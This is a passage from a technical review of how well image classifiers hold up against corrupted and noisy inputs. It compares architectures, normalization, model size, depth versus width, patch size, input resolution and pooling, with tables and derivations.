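| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 | 50.5 | XCiT-L | 83.0 | 50.2 | −0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 | 50.5 | Swin-S | 83.2 | 45.1 | −5.4 |

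The transformers handle corrupted images better than the older convolutional designs, but not better than ConvNeXt. ViT-B leads ResNet-50 by 11 points, while ConvNeXt-S leads Swin-S by 5 points, so a researcher who tested only one of these pairs would, depending on the pair, credit the advantage to attention or to convolution.

ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S are the most informative pair to compare. They have nearly the same number of parameters, and both use a hierarchical layout, layer normalization and a stem that cuts the image into small patches. The main difference is that ConvNeXt uses 7×7 convolutions where Swin uses attention within 7×7 windows. If attention were the main source of robustness, Swin-S should be more robust than ConvNeXt-S. But Swin's attention is local, so this comparison can't show the effect of attention across the whole image.

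XCiT is a less typical transformer. It computes attention between channels instead of positions, and uses small convolutions to pass information between neighbouring patches. XCiT-L does as well as ConvNeXt-S here, but has almost four times as many parameters.

The ARES benchmark paper concludes that modern design features (patch-based input, larger kernels, and fewer activation and normalization layers) matter more than self-attention. This is a plausible reading of the results, but the study did not vary those features one at a time. The conclusion is also based on average accuracy across ten datasets, only one of which is ImageNet-C.

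The comparison also depends on training data. With ImageNet-1k alone, the convolutional ConvNeXt-L scores 55.4 on ImageNet-C and the transformer ViT-L scores 35.4. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-L leads slightly, with 65.3 to ConvNeXt-L's 63.7.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, argue that comparisons between ResNet and ViT are unfair to convolutional networks because ViTs usually have better training recipes and have features, such as layer normalization, that ResNet lacks. They therefore compared ConvNeXt-B with DeiT3-B/16, a ViT-B/16 with an improved training recipe. The two networks have 89 and 87 million parameters, were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and both reach 85.5% clean accuracy. A second pair, trained as CLIP models on the same 400 million image-text pairs, reaches 66.3% and 67.0%.

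Vishniakov and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and ViT had similar average robustness with both kinds of training. In their conclusion, however, they list robustness among the advantages of the supervised ConvNeXt, which is a stronger claim than that result supports. Six of the seven test sets in the average contain natural images or sketches, so it provides little evidence about robustness to corruptions. Still, the ViTs had more shape bias than the ConvNeXts without being more robust on average, which is further evidence against shape bias as a general explanation for robustness.

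### State-space models

State-space models offer another test of whether attention matters, because they can pass information across the whole image without it. A state-space model reads the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. If $x_t$ holds the features of patch $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state, then

$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t$$

where $y_t$ is the output and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned. Starting from an empty state and substituting repeatedly gives

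$$y_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}CA^kB\,x_{t-k}$$

With fixed matrices, this is a convolution whose kernel is as long as the sequence. Most recent vision models of this kind build on Mamba, which makes the parameters depend on the input, so different images get different weights, as with attention. VMamba applies Mamba to images by scanning the patches along four paths: down, up, left to right and right to left.

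*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared VMamba and MambaVision, a hybrid of Mamba and attention, with ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. On noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions, the state-space models had a smaller average drop in performance than Swin and ConvNeXt.

*CNS-Bench* gives a similar ranking for more than 40 classifiers, with state-space models ahead of transformers and convolutional networks. Its images were generated by a diffusion model and cover 14 changes in style and weather at five severities. ImageNet-C also includes snow, but it has nothing like the changes in artistic style. Rankings also varied with the type and severity of the change, so the result is only indirect evidence about corruption error.

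Malik and colleagues also blanked out randomly chosen patches in 5,000 validation images. All six networks in this table classified at least 96% of the undamaged images correctly.

| Network | Main token mixer | Accuracy with half the patches blanked out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 2.4 |
| MambaVision-T | State-space, convolution and attention | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 70.1 |
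| ViT-S | Attention | 85.1 |
| VMamba-T | State-space | 86.5 |
| Swin-T | Attention in windows | 91.1 |

The difference between the two convolutional networks is far larger than the difference between ConvNeXt-T and any of the others. VMamba-T does about as well as ViT-S without using attention, while MambaVision-T, which uses attention, falls below ConvNeXt-T. Missing patches are not an ImageNet-C corruption, and Swin ranks first here but loses to ConvNeXt in the ARES benchmark. Within the VMamba family, the small version gets 78.4%, below both the tiny version and the base version (90.9%), so a difference of several points between single checkpoints may have little to do with the token mixer.

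These results suggest that attention is not necessary for good corruption robustness, but they don't show that the token mixer is irrelevant. VMamba shares attention's global reach and image-dependent weights, either of which could help. ConvNeXt's convolutions have neither, but its other design features or its training may make up for this.

### Batch normalization and its stored statistics

Normalization could explain part of the difference between older convolutional networks, most of which use batch normalization, and transformers, most of which use layer normalization. Large collections provide little direct evidence about this. The best comparison in the 2019 ImageNet-C results is VGG-19, whose mCE is 81.6 with batch normalization and 88.9 without it. Batch normalization helps there, but only compared with no normalization, which designers of current networks don't usually consider.

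The mechanism gives a clearer reason to expect an effect. At test time, batch normalization rescales each channel with the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ that it stored during training:

$$\hat{x}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}+\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and the formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. On clean images, the fraction has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, which is what the next layer learned to expect. Corruption changes the channel's actual mean and standard deviation to $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, but the stored values stay the same. The fraction then has

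$$\text{mean}=\frac{\mu_t-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}$$

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 4, and fog lowers the actual mean and standard deviation to 1 each. After normalization, the channel has a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Many convolutional networks then apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If the values are normally distributed, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, half of them are positive on clean images but only 16% are positive in fog. The next layer therefore gets a much weaker signal, and its stored statistics no longer match its inputs either.

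One remedy is to run the network on unlabelled images with the same corruption, measure $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, and use them in place of the stored values. This leaves the learned weights unchanged. With only a few images, the new estimates are unreliable, so a user can blend them with the stored ones.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this remedy in *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*. Re-estimating the statistics improved corruption robustness across 25 models and lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2. A large part of ResNet-50's corruption error therefore comes from outdated statistics, and its learned filters are better than its usual score indicates.

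This improvement is larger than many of the architecture gaps above. An mCE of 62.2 corresponds to a score of 37.8 on the ARES benchmark's scale, where the ViT-B with the same clean accuracy scores 34.3. The adapted ResNet-50 thus passes the ViT-B, which led it by 11 points before adaptation. The comparison favors the ResNet, because only it was adapted with extra corrupted images. Re-estimation needs a supply of images with similar corruption. A fixed camera in fog can provide these, but a website that receives photographs from many users can't.

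The experiment compares two ways of using batch normalization, so it doesn't show how well the same networks would do with layer normalization. Layer normalization has no stored statistics to become outdated. In most transformers it averages over the channels at each position, so it cancels a corruption that halves every value at a position. But if a corruption raises only one channel, most of that shift remains, whereas re-estimated batch statistics would remove it. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization could therefore bring a smaller gain than re-estimation does, or a larger one if it also changes what the network learns.

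Outdated statistics might also contribute to ResNet-50's 2.4% accuracy on images with blanked-out patches, since blank patches change the averages of many channels. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating the experiment with re-estimated statistics.

### What the published comparisons cannot separate

ConvNeXt combines convolution with layer normalization, which helps separate the effect of the token mixer from that of normalization. ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S both use layer normalization, so the type of normalization can't explain the result when ConvNeXt-S beats Swin-S. Comparing ConvNeXt with ResNet is less useful for isolating normalization, because ConvNeXt also has larger kernels, a different stem and a newer training recipe, and ConvNeXt-S has more parameters than ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-S scores 27.2 points higher than ResNet-50 on the ARES scale. Re-estimating ResNet-50's normalization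 statistics recovers 14.5 points, a little over half of that gap. Normalization could therefore be important, but this result doesn't show how much of the gap is due to layer normalization.

| Comparison | What the networks share | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B | Clean accuracy, training data | Token mixer, normalization, layout, stem, size, recipe |
| ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S | Clean accuracy, size, training data, normalization, hierarchical layout | Token mixer, details of the blocks |
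| ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B/16 | Clean accuracy, size, pretraining data, normalization | Token mixer, layout, patch size, recipe |
| VGG-19 with and without batch normalization | Convolutional layers, training data | Presence of normalization, possibly the recipe |

Comparing models trained on the same data is not enough to isolate the effect of the token mixer. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's CLIP models, some of which use a ResNet as their image network and others a ViT. All were trained on the same data, which is a better control than most comparisons of published models have. But the models also differ in input resolution, patch size and activation function, and these differences could also contribute to any gap between the two groups.

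The 0.07 gap found by Hesse and colleagues has the same problem. RegNet-Y and EfficientNetV2 use batch normalization, and most of the transformers use layer normalization, so the gap combines the effects of the token mixer, normalization and any differences in training. As in the earlier example of collinearity, regression could separate the two attributes only by relying on the few networks that combine them in an unusual way. Among convolutional networks, these are mostly ConvNeXts, which share many other features.

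There is even less evidence on the rarer token mixers. The two Mixer studies tested one family in two sizes, and Malik and colleagues tested one pure state-space family and one hybrid. The effect of MLP mixing therefore can't be separated from the effects of MLP-Mixer's other features, and much the same is true of VMamba.

Comparing networks that differ only in their normalization layers would give better evidence on normalization. Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet one step at a time, so testing the networks from just before and after the normalization change on ImageNet-C would be a good start. Training both versions several times would show whether the difference exceeds normal variation between runs, and re-estimating the batch-normalized version's statistics would show how much of the difference comes from outdated statistics.

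## Model size, depth, width and multi-stage layout

Larger networks usually make fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but "larger" can mean more parameters, more layers or more channels. Published model families often change all three at once, and the stage layout also affects the parameter count.

In a standard transformer, each block has four attention matrices of size $w\times w$, where $w$ is the width, and two MLP matrices with $4w^2$ weights each. With $L$ blocks, the total is about

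$$P\approx 12Lw^2$$

Doubling the depth doubles the parameter count, while doubling the width quadruples it. ViT-Large has twice the depth and 1.33 times the width of ViT-Base, so it has about 3.6 times as many parameters.

Convolutional networks have parameters spread unevenly across their layers. A 3×3 convolution with a given number of channels has the same number of weights on a 56×56 grid as on a 7×7 grid, so late stages, which have the most channels, hold most of the convolutional parameters. In VGG-11, a single fully connected layer after the last stage holds about 103 million of the network's 133 million parameters, so VGG-19 has only 8% more parameters despite having twice as many convolutional layers.

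Hesse and colleagues report clean accuracy and relative corrupted accuracy, and multiplying the two gives absolute accuracy on ImageNet-C. With batch normalization, VGG-11 classifies about 29% of corrupted images correctly and VGG-19 about 36%. This is a clear gain from extra depth with almost no change in size. Without batch normalization, VGG-11 gets 26%, while a ShuffleNet V2 with the same clean accuracy and only 2 million parameters gets 28%.

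### Parameter count across collections

Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.44 between parameter count and relative corrupted accuracy. Parameter count has a correlation of 0.31 with clean accuracy, and clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.62 with relative corrupted accuracy. From these three values, the partial correlation between size and relative corrupted accuracy, with clean accuracy held fixed, is

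$$\frac{0.44-0.31\times0.62}{\sqrt{(1-0.31^2)(1-0.62^2)}}\approx0.33$$

The association is moderate, and clean accuracy explains only part of it. But the calculation includes the 57 A1, A2 and A3 checkpoints, whose near-zero corruption scores are probably wrong. These checkpoints average 39 million parameters, compared with 55 million for the collection without its extremes, so they may make small networks look worse than they are. Training data could also contribute to the association, because the largest networks in the collection were often trained on the most data.

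The association with model size is stronger among transformers than among convolutional networks. But all the A1, A2 and A3 checkpoints are convolutional, so faulty scores may be obscuring part of the relationship among convolutional networks.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) plots mCE against parameter count for 35 networks trained on ImageNet-1k. mCE fell roughly linearly up to about 100 million parameters and very little beyond that. Networks of similar size could still differ greatly. For example, the transformer MaxViT-B had a lower mCE than the slightly larger convolutional network ResNeXt-101.

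In the 2026 study of image scale, Kirupakaran found no significant correlation between parameter count and a measure called residual robustness (r = −0.05, p = 0.85).

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study measures size. Wang and colleagues fit a straight line to parameter counts in millions, while a rank correlation uses only the order of those counts. The DeiT3 family of vision transformers shows the difference. With ImageNet-1k training, its small, base and large versions have 22, 87 and 304 million parameters and classify about 60%, 66% and 70% of corrupted images correctly. For every 10 million parameters added, accuracy rises by 1.0 point from small to base but by only 0.15 points from base to large, so the curve looks almost flat after the base model when parameters are plotted in millions. The gain per doubling of size shrinks less, from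 3.2 points to 1.9. The rank correlation within this family is 1 because each larger version is more accurate.

The choice of networks also matters, because few families extend far beyond 100 million parameters, and those that do behave differently. The following changes in ImageNet-C accuracy come from Hesse and colleagues' scores.

| Step | Parameters (millions) | Change with ImageNet-1k only (points) | Change with ImageNet-21k pretraining (points) |
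|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT, base to large | 120 to 212 | 0.0 | – |
| XCiT, medium to large | 84 to 189 | 0.0 | – |
| ConvNeXt, base to large | 89 to 198 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2, base to large | 89 to 198 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| DeiT3, base to large | 87 to 304 | +3.3 | +6.8 |
| ViT/16, base to large | 87 to 304 | −10.3 | +5.1 |

The published scores have only two decimals, so these changes can be off by about a point. Still, adding parameters at this size brings little in the ImageNet-1k column, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues. The larger ViT does much worse than the smaller one. Its clean accuracy is also a point lower, which suggests that the training recipe didn't suit a network of that size. DeiT3-L has the same number of parameters and was trained on the same images, but it doesn't have this problem.

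In three of the four families with both kinds of training, all except ConvNeXt V2, the larger network gains more from additional data. This fits the finding of Djolonga and colleagues (2021) that larger networks and larger training sets both improve robustness. But the two pairs of ViTs also differ in training recipe.

A small network that learns from a large one can be as robust to corruption as some much larger networks. Wang and colleagues tested a BiT ResNet-50 trained to imitate a BiT ResNet-152, which had learned from ImageNet-21k. It did at least as well on corrupted images as BiT-101 and BiT-152 networks trained with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. The networks differed in training method as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size is unimportant.

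The third reason for the disagreement is that the studies score robustness differently. Relative corrupted accuracy still depends on clean accuracy, while residual robustness is the part of corrupted accuracy that a regression on clean accuracy leaves unexplained. If larger networks do better on corrupted images only because they recognize objects better in general, relative corrupted accuracy will rise with size but residual robustness won't.

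### Tolerance to smaller images

Kirupakaran scored 20 classifiers, with 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters, by the smallest image scale at which each keeps a set share of its accuracy, so lower scores are better. The paper doesn't give that share, which makes the scores hard to reproduce or interpret in absolute terms.

Clean accuracy has a correlation of −0.89 with this score (95% confidence interval −0.96 to −0.78). Parameter count alone explains 37% of the variation, but it adds almost nothing once clean accuracy is included. Together, these results imply that size and clean accuracy have a correlation of roughly 0.7 among these 20 networks, more than twice the rank correlation in the 326-model collection. With so few networks and such closely related predictors, a small separate effect of size would be hard to detect. The study also cannot test whether gains stop at 100 million parameters,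 because its largest network is below that size.

Kirupakaran also checked whether networks with more stable internal features tolerated smaller images better, and found no association (r = −0.003).

The residuals suggest that depth may help, but they are too erratic to support a conclusion. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 need larger images than their clean accuracy predicts (by 0.022 and 0.031 on the relative scale), while ResNet-152 can use smaller ones (by 0.038). The paper's interpretation of these signs is the opposite, as it is for Swin-T. EfficientNet-B0 and B1 are close in size, yet their residuals differ by 0.079, more than those of ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 do.

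Shrinking an image removes fine detail but adds no noise, fog or compression damage, so these results may not apply to corruption error in general.

### Depth in the ResNet series

Comparing models within one family avoids many of the differences between architectures. The original ResNets in the collection of Hesse and colleagues all had standard training on ImageNet-1k. The last column gives effective robustness relative to a line through AlexNet and ResNet-50 on logit axes.

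| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Relative corrupted accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 70 | 33 | 37 | 0.47 | +2 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 73 | 38 | 35 | 0.52 | +3 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76 | 39 | 37 | 0.51 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 44 | 77 | 44 | 33 | 0.57 | +4 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 78 | 44 | 34 | 0.57 | +3 |

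From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, corrupted accuracy rises by about 12 points and clean accuracy by eight. Effective robustness has no steady trend. ResNet-50 scores zero because it helps define the line that predicts corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy, and the other four models lie two to four points above that line. Most of the gain in corrupted accuracy is therefore about what the models' clean accuracy would predict.

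The series varies block design as well as depth. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same number of blocks in each stage, but ResNet-50's blocks have three layers instead of two and more output channels. The step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 isolates depth better, since it only increases the third stage from 6 blocks to 23. This raises clean accuracy by one point and corrupted accuracy by five. ResNet-152 adds more blocks in the second and third stages and gains almost nothing.

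Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with different weights. Their ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have mCEs of 68.0, 56.7 and 57.0, and clean accuracies of 80.1%, 81.9% and 82.6%. However, the survey's results table doesn't include the networks' training recipes. If ResNet-50 had a different recipe from the other two, part of the 11-point improvement in mCE would come from training.

### Depth compared with width

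In several model families, one step up in size adds only depth and another adds only width. In ConvNeXt and Swin, the small version has more third-stage blocks than the tiny version, and the base version is a third wider than the small one. BiT and Wide ResNet start from ResNet-50 and include both deeper and wider networks. The accuracies again come from Hesse and colleagues.

| Step | What grows | Parameters (millions) | Clean change (points) | Corrupted change (points) | Corrupted change per doubling of parameters |
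|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 | Depth | 26 to 44 | +1 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| ResNet-50 to Wide ResNet-50 | Width | 26 to 69 | +2 | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| BiT-50 to BiT-101 | Depth | 26 to 44 | +2 | +6.0 | +7.9 |
| BiT-50 to BiT-50, three times as wide | Width | 26 to 217 | +4 | +8.9 | +2.9 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny to small | Depth | 29 to 50 | +1 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| ConvNeXt, small to base | Width | 50 to 89 | 0 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
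| Swin, tiny to small | Depth | 28 to 50 | +2 | +4.6 | +5.5 |
| Swin, small to base | Width | 50 to 88 | +1 | +1.5 | +1.9 |

In all four families, extra depth improves accuracy on corrupted images more per added parameter than extra width does. For ConvNeXt and Swin, this could be because the depth step comes first. Gains usually shrink as networks grow, so a step from 28 to 50 million parameters should help more than a step from 50 to 88 million, whether it adds depth or width.

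The ResNets avoid this problem because the deeper and wider versions both start from the same ResNet-50, and a Wide ResNet-101 combines the two changes. Going from 50 to 101 layers adds 5.1 points of corrupted accuracy at normal width and 2.9 points at double width. Doubling the width inside each block adds 3.4 points at 50 layers and 1.1 points at 101. On clean images, width helps more than depth, adding two points rather than one. This is the best evidence in the collection that depth and width affect corruption error differently, but it comes from four checkpoints, each from a single training run, and rounding alone could shift any of these differences by a point.

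Several transformer series vary only in width. DeiT3's small, medium and base versions all have 12 blocks, and their accuracy rises with width, from 81% to 83% and 84% on clean images and from 60% to 63% and 66% on corrupted ones. Greater width doesn't always help. XCiT has three versions with 24 main blocks and 48, 84 and 189 million parameters. All three score 0.83 on clean accuracy and 0.74 on relative corrupted accuracy, so the fourfold increase in size brought no gain on either clean or corrupted images.

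These results include no comparable evidence on depth alone for isotropic transformers, because the step from base to large in ViT and DeiT3 doubles the depth but also increases the width by a third.

### Hierarchical and isotropic networks

Swin and ViT are the usual examples of hierarchical and isotropic transformers, but they also differ in how far attention reaches, since Swin limits it to small windows. PiT helps to separate these two features. It shrinks the feature map in stages, as Swin does, but keeps attention global, and its developers used the training recipe of DeiT, an isotropic ViT. These are the accuracies on corrupted images, with clean accuracy in brackets, from the results of Hesse and colleagues:

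| Parameters (millions) | DeiT: isotropic, global attention | PiT: hierarchical, global attention | Swin: hierarchical, attention in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 43.9% (72%) | 43.8% (73%) | – |
| 22 to 28 | 56.8% (80%) | 56.7% (81%) | 53.5% (81%) |
| 74 to 88 | 61.5% (82%) | 60.7% (82%) | 59.6% (84%) |

DeiT and PiT have almost the same corruption error at every size, so a hierarchical layout doesn't seem to make much difference by itself. Swin does worse than both on corrupted images, even though its clean accuracy is as high or higher. Its windowed attention therefore seems a more likely cause than its multi-stage layout.

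SwinV2, a later version of Swin, allows a closer test because its developers released each network with windows of both 8×8 and 16×16 positions, keeping the parameter count and stage layout the same. The larger windows raise corrupted accuracy by 4.0 points in the tiny version, 3.4 in the small and 5.8 in the base, while clean accuracy rises by a point or less. At the usual input size of 256 pixels, the larger window covers the whole 16×16 grid of the third stage, which contains most of the blocks.

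Wang and colleagues report that, in the experiments behind the Robust Vision Transformer, restricting attention to local areas also made transformers less robust. But ConvNeXt, whose convolutions are local too, is more robust than Swin in the ARES benchmark, so local operations aren't necessarily harmful.

Another comparison favors the hierarchical design. Hiera-B, a hierarchical transformer, and ViT-B/16 both learned to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet images before fine-tuning. Hiera-B has 52 million parameters and classifies 65% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 60% for the ViT, which has 87 million. However, Hiera-B also starts from much smaller patches, so its lead may have little to do with its multi-stage layout.

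There is even less evidence on how to divide blocks among the stages. The deeper ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin models add blocks mainly or only to the third stage, so adding depth elsewhere may not bring the same gains. A test of stage layout would require moving blocks between stages while keeping the total fixed, and none of these series includes such a comparison.

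## Patch size, input resolution, pooling and pixel scaling under noise

Before an image reaches a network's main blocks, software resizes it and rescales its pixel values, and the stem turns the result into features. Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that these early steps strongly affect how a network copes with Gaussian noise. In matched pairs from their 1,174 timm checkpoints, four attributes were associated with a better rank under noise: larger stem kernels or patches, lower input resolution, average pooling instead of max pooling, and supervised training instead of CLIP pretraining.

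The improvements of up to 506 ranks and 21.6 percentage points in the abstract come from separate experiments. The 224-pixel, patch-32 network in the earlier four-checkpoint comparison rose 506 ranks under noise, 131 more than its patch-16 counterpart. The 21.6-point improvement came from changing the pixel scaling of a CLIP model while fine-tuning it on photographs of pets.

### Patch size in matched checkpoints

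Judging by the model names, the following ViT-Base results include nine pairs of models that differ only in patch size and nine that differ only in resolution. Each cell gives accuracy under noise in percent, then the rank difference in brackets. LAION-2B is a set of about two billion image-text pairs from the web, and ImageNet-12k is a large subset of ImageNet-21k.

| Training | Patch 16, 224 pixels | Patch 16, 384 pixels | Patch 32, 224 pixels | Patch 32, 384 pixels |
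|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg, ImageNet-1k | 62.2 (−375) | 60.2 (−152) | 58.4 (−506) | 59.7 (−354) |
| AugReg, ImageNet-21k | 71.2 (−65) | 70.9 (+79) | 65.3 (−327) | 63.7 (+25) |
| OpenAI CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | 67.1 (+158) | 68.6 (+175) | 63.9 (−163) | – |
| OpenAI CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12k, then 1k | 70.8 (+74) | 69.1 (+208) | – | 68.4 (+102) |
| LAION-2B CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | 67.9 (+143) | 66.6 (+265) | 63.1 (−54) | – |
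| LAION-2B CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12k, then 1k | 71.2 (+75) | 70.4 (+172) | 65.6 (−33) | 65.6 (+203) |

By rank difference, patch 32 does better than patch 16 in eight of the nine pairs. The exception is the last row at 384 pixels, where patch 32 falls by 203 places and patch 16 by 172. But patch 32 has lower noisy accuracy in all nine pairs, by 4.1 points on average, and loses more points from clean to noisy images in five of them. Its clean accuracy is also 2.9 points lower on average, and rank difference tends to favour checkpoints that start lower.

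The ImageNet-21k checkpoints at 224 pixels show the same trend over a wider range. Noisy accuracy is 73.50% with patch 8, 71.19% with patch 16 and 65.31% with patch 32. Kim and colleagues still recommend the patch-32 checkpoint as a practical example of a noise-resistant ViT-Base. It needs much less computation than patch 8 because it processes 49 patches instead of 784. But the smaller patch sizes are a better choice for labelling noisy photographs correctly when enough computation is available.

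These pairs therefore support the claim that larger patches often improve a checkpoint's position relative to others of similar clean accuracy, but not the broader claim that larger patches make ViTs more accurate under noise.

### Why a larger kernel can reduce noise

The proposed mechanism is averaging. Suppose every pixel has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a stem filter averages a square of $k\times k$ pixels. Each pixel then has a weight of $1/k^2$, and the variance of the output noise is

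$$k^2\left(\frac{1}{k^2}\right)^2\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

Going from patch 16 to patch 32 would cut the noise variance to a quarter and its standard deviation to half.

Kim and colleagues extend this to other filters that blur. For a filter with weights $h_t$, the noise gain $\gamma$ is the output noise variance divided by the input noise variance, which equals $\sum_t h_t^2$. They assume that the filter's response to a pattern of spatial frequency $r$ is at most $(1+\beta kr)^{-1-\delta}$, where $\beta$ and $\delta$ are positive constants that don't depend on kernel size. The filter must therefore suppress fine detail, and more strongly as $k$ grows. Independent pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so adding up the squared response over the two-dimensional frequency plane gives

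$$\gamma(k)\le c\int_0^{\pi}\frac{r\,dr}{(1+\beta kr)^{2+2\delta}}\le\frac{C}{k^2}$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. Intuitively, a blur filter that is twice as wide lets through half the range of frequencies in each direction, and so a quarter of the noise.

In a simulation, a 16×16 averaging filter had a gain of 0.00389, close to the 0.00391 predicted by the formula. The test of the frequency assumption also used averaging and Gaussian blur filters. These checks confirm the calculation for filters that blur, but they don't show that trained stems blur. Many stem filters respond to edges or colour contrasts. For example, a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour violates the frequency assumption. Its weights are 1 and −1, so its noise gain is 2 whether the patch is 16 or 32 pixels wide.

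Even when the assumption holds, $C/k^2$ is only an upper bound. A particular 16×16 filter could have a gain far below its bound while a 32×32 filter has a gain close to its own, so the theorem doesn't determine which of two given networks passes on less noise. The theorem also covers only the noise, but averaging removes real image detail too, which could explain why patch 32 has lower accuracy on both clean and noisy images.

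Kim and colleagues also trained ResNets from scratch with different kernel sizes and reported that larger kernels helped under noise. They used five datasets, covering pets, general objects, aircraft, birds and cars, with 7,000 to 16,000 images each. They averaged every result over five training runs. The noise was half as strong as in the ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 10% to 22% of the pixel range.

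One comparison in their appendix points the other way. ResNet-AA-50 uses average pooling and the usual 7×7 stem, while ResNet-AA-50-D replaces that stem with three 3×3 layers. ResNet-AA-50-D did better under noise on all five datasets, with an average accuracy of 50.7% compared with 46.0% for ResNet-AA-50. Its lead on clean images was smaller, at 3.0 points. The two networks may also differ in later downsampling layers, so the stem isn't necessarily responsible. But kernel size can be a poor guide to how many pixels a stem combines, since three stacked 3×3 layers, the first with a stride of two, cover 11×11 pixels.

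### Input resolution

The evidence on resolution is more consistent. In the ViT-Base results above, the 224-pixel model has a better rank difference than the 384-pixel model in all nine pairs. The higher resolution takes more computation and raises clean accuracy in every pair, by 1.8 points on average, but it lowers noisy accuracy by an average of 0.6 points.

Resolution has only a small effect on noisy accuracy, though, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, gains 1.5 points under noise at 384 pixels, and the patch-32 AugReg checkpoint trained on ImageNet-1k gains 1.2. For the patch-32 LAION-2B checkpoint, noisy accuracy changes by only 0.01 points, but the rank difference goes from −33 to +203 because clean accuracy rises by two points.

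Kim and colleagues explain the pattern with a second theorem, which follows from the first. Shrinking a photograph by a factor of $s$ normally averages neighbouring pixels and then keeps one value for each small area. If the averaging filter grows in proportion to $s$, the noise variance is at most a constant times $1/s^2$. The result depends on the averaging, also called anti-aliasing, because discarding values doesn't change the variance of those that remain. Software that keeps every second pixel without averaging would leave the noise unchanged.

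It also matters that the noise in this study was present before resizing, because shrinking an image averages out some of its noise. Preparing a 500×375-pixel photograph, a common size in ImageNet, for a 224-pixel network typically shrinks it by a factor of about 1.5. If the resizing simply averaged neighboring pixels, 44% of the noise variance would remain. A 384-pixel network receives the same photograph at about its original size, with nearly all its noise.

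This averaging does not seem to fully explain the effects of patch size and resolution. If it did, only the number of original pixels in each patch would matter. A 32-pixel patch at a resolution of 384 spans a twelfth of the image's width, while a 16-pixel patch at 224 spans a fourteenth, so the first combination should suffer slightly less from noise. But in all four recipes that include both, the first combination has a worse rank difference, and its noisy accuracy is 2.4 to 7.5 points lower. Its clean accuracy is also lower, but by about a point or less, which is too little to account for most of the larger gaps.

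The mechanism also depends on the test. ImageNet-C adds noise to images that are already 224 pixels wide, so a network with a smaller input gets no special benefit from shrinking the original photograph. High resolution can still worsen results on this test. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports worse ImageNet-C results for a network fine-tuned to take larger images, and attributes them to the mismatch between the network's resolution and that of the test images.

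Higher test resolution can improve robustness to adversarial changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested adversarially trained networks at resolutions from 192 to 384 pixels and found that all were most robust at 256 or 288, above their training resolution. Adversarial changes don't average out as random noise does, because an attacker chooses them to fool the network.

### Max pooling and average pooling

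A standard ResNet stem ends with max pooling over 3×3 windows. Noise makes the largest value in a window too large on average. For example, if four neighbouring values should all be 5, and noise changes them to 6, 5.5, 4.5 and 4, average pooling still returns 5 but max pooling returns 6.

For a window of $m$ values with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, average pooling has no bias and an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The bias of max pooling is positive or zero. When all the noise-free values in a 3×3 window are equal, the bias is about $1.49\sigma$ and the mean squared error is $2.56\sigma^2$, compared with $0.11\sigma^2$ for average pooling. In this case, the error of max pooling grows roughly in proportion to $\log m$.

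Equal values are an unfavourable case for max pooling. If one value is much larger than the others, noise rarely changes which one is largest, and the mean squared error approaches $\sigma^2$. Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound of $\sigma^2(2\ln(2m)+2)$ for any set of values, which is $7.8\sigma^2$ for a 3×3 window. This is three times the error for equal values, so the bound is a poor guide to the typical error. In a real stem, the noise isn't independent, because neighbouring filter positions overlap and share pixels. As a result, averaging removes less noise and max pooling has less bias.

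The controlled test used ResNet-50-D with three kinds of stem pooling. Nearest-neighbour pooling keeps the value at one fixed position in each window. These are test accuracies under noise, in percent.

| Dataset | Max pooling | Nearest-neighbour pooling | Average pooling | Gain from max to average |
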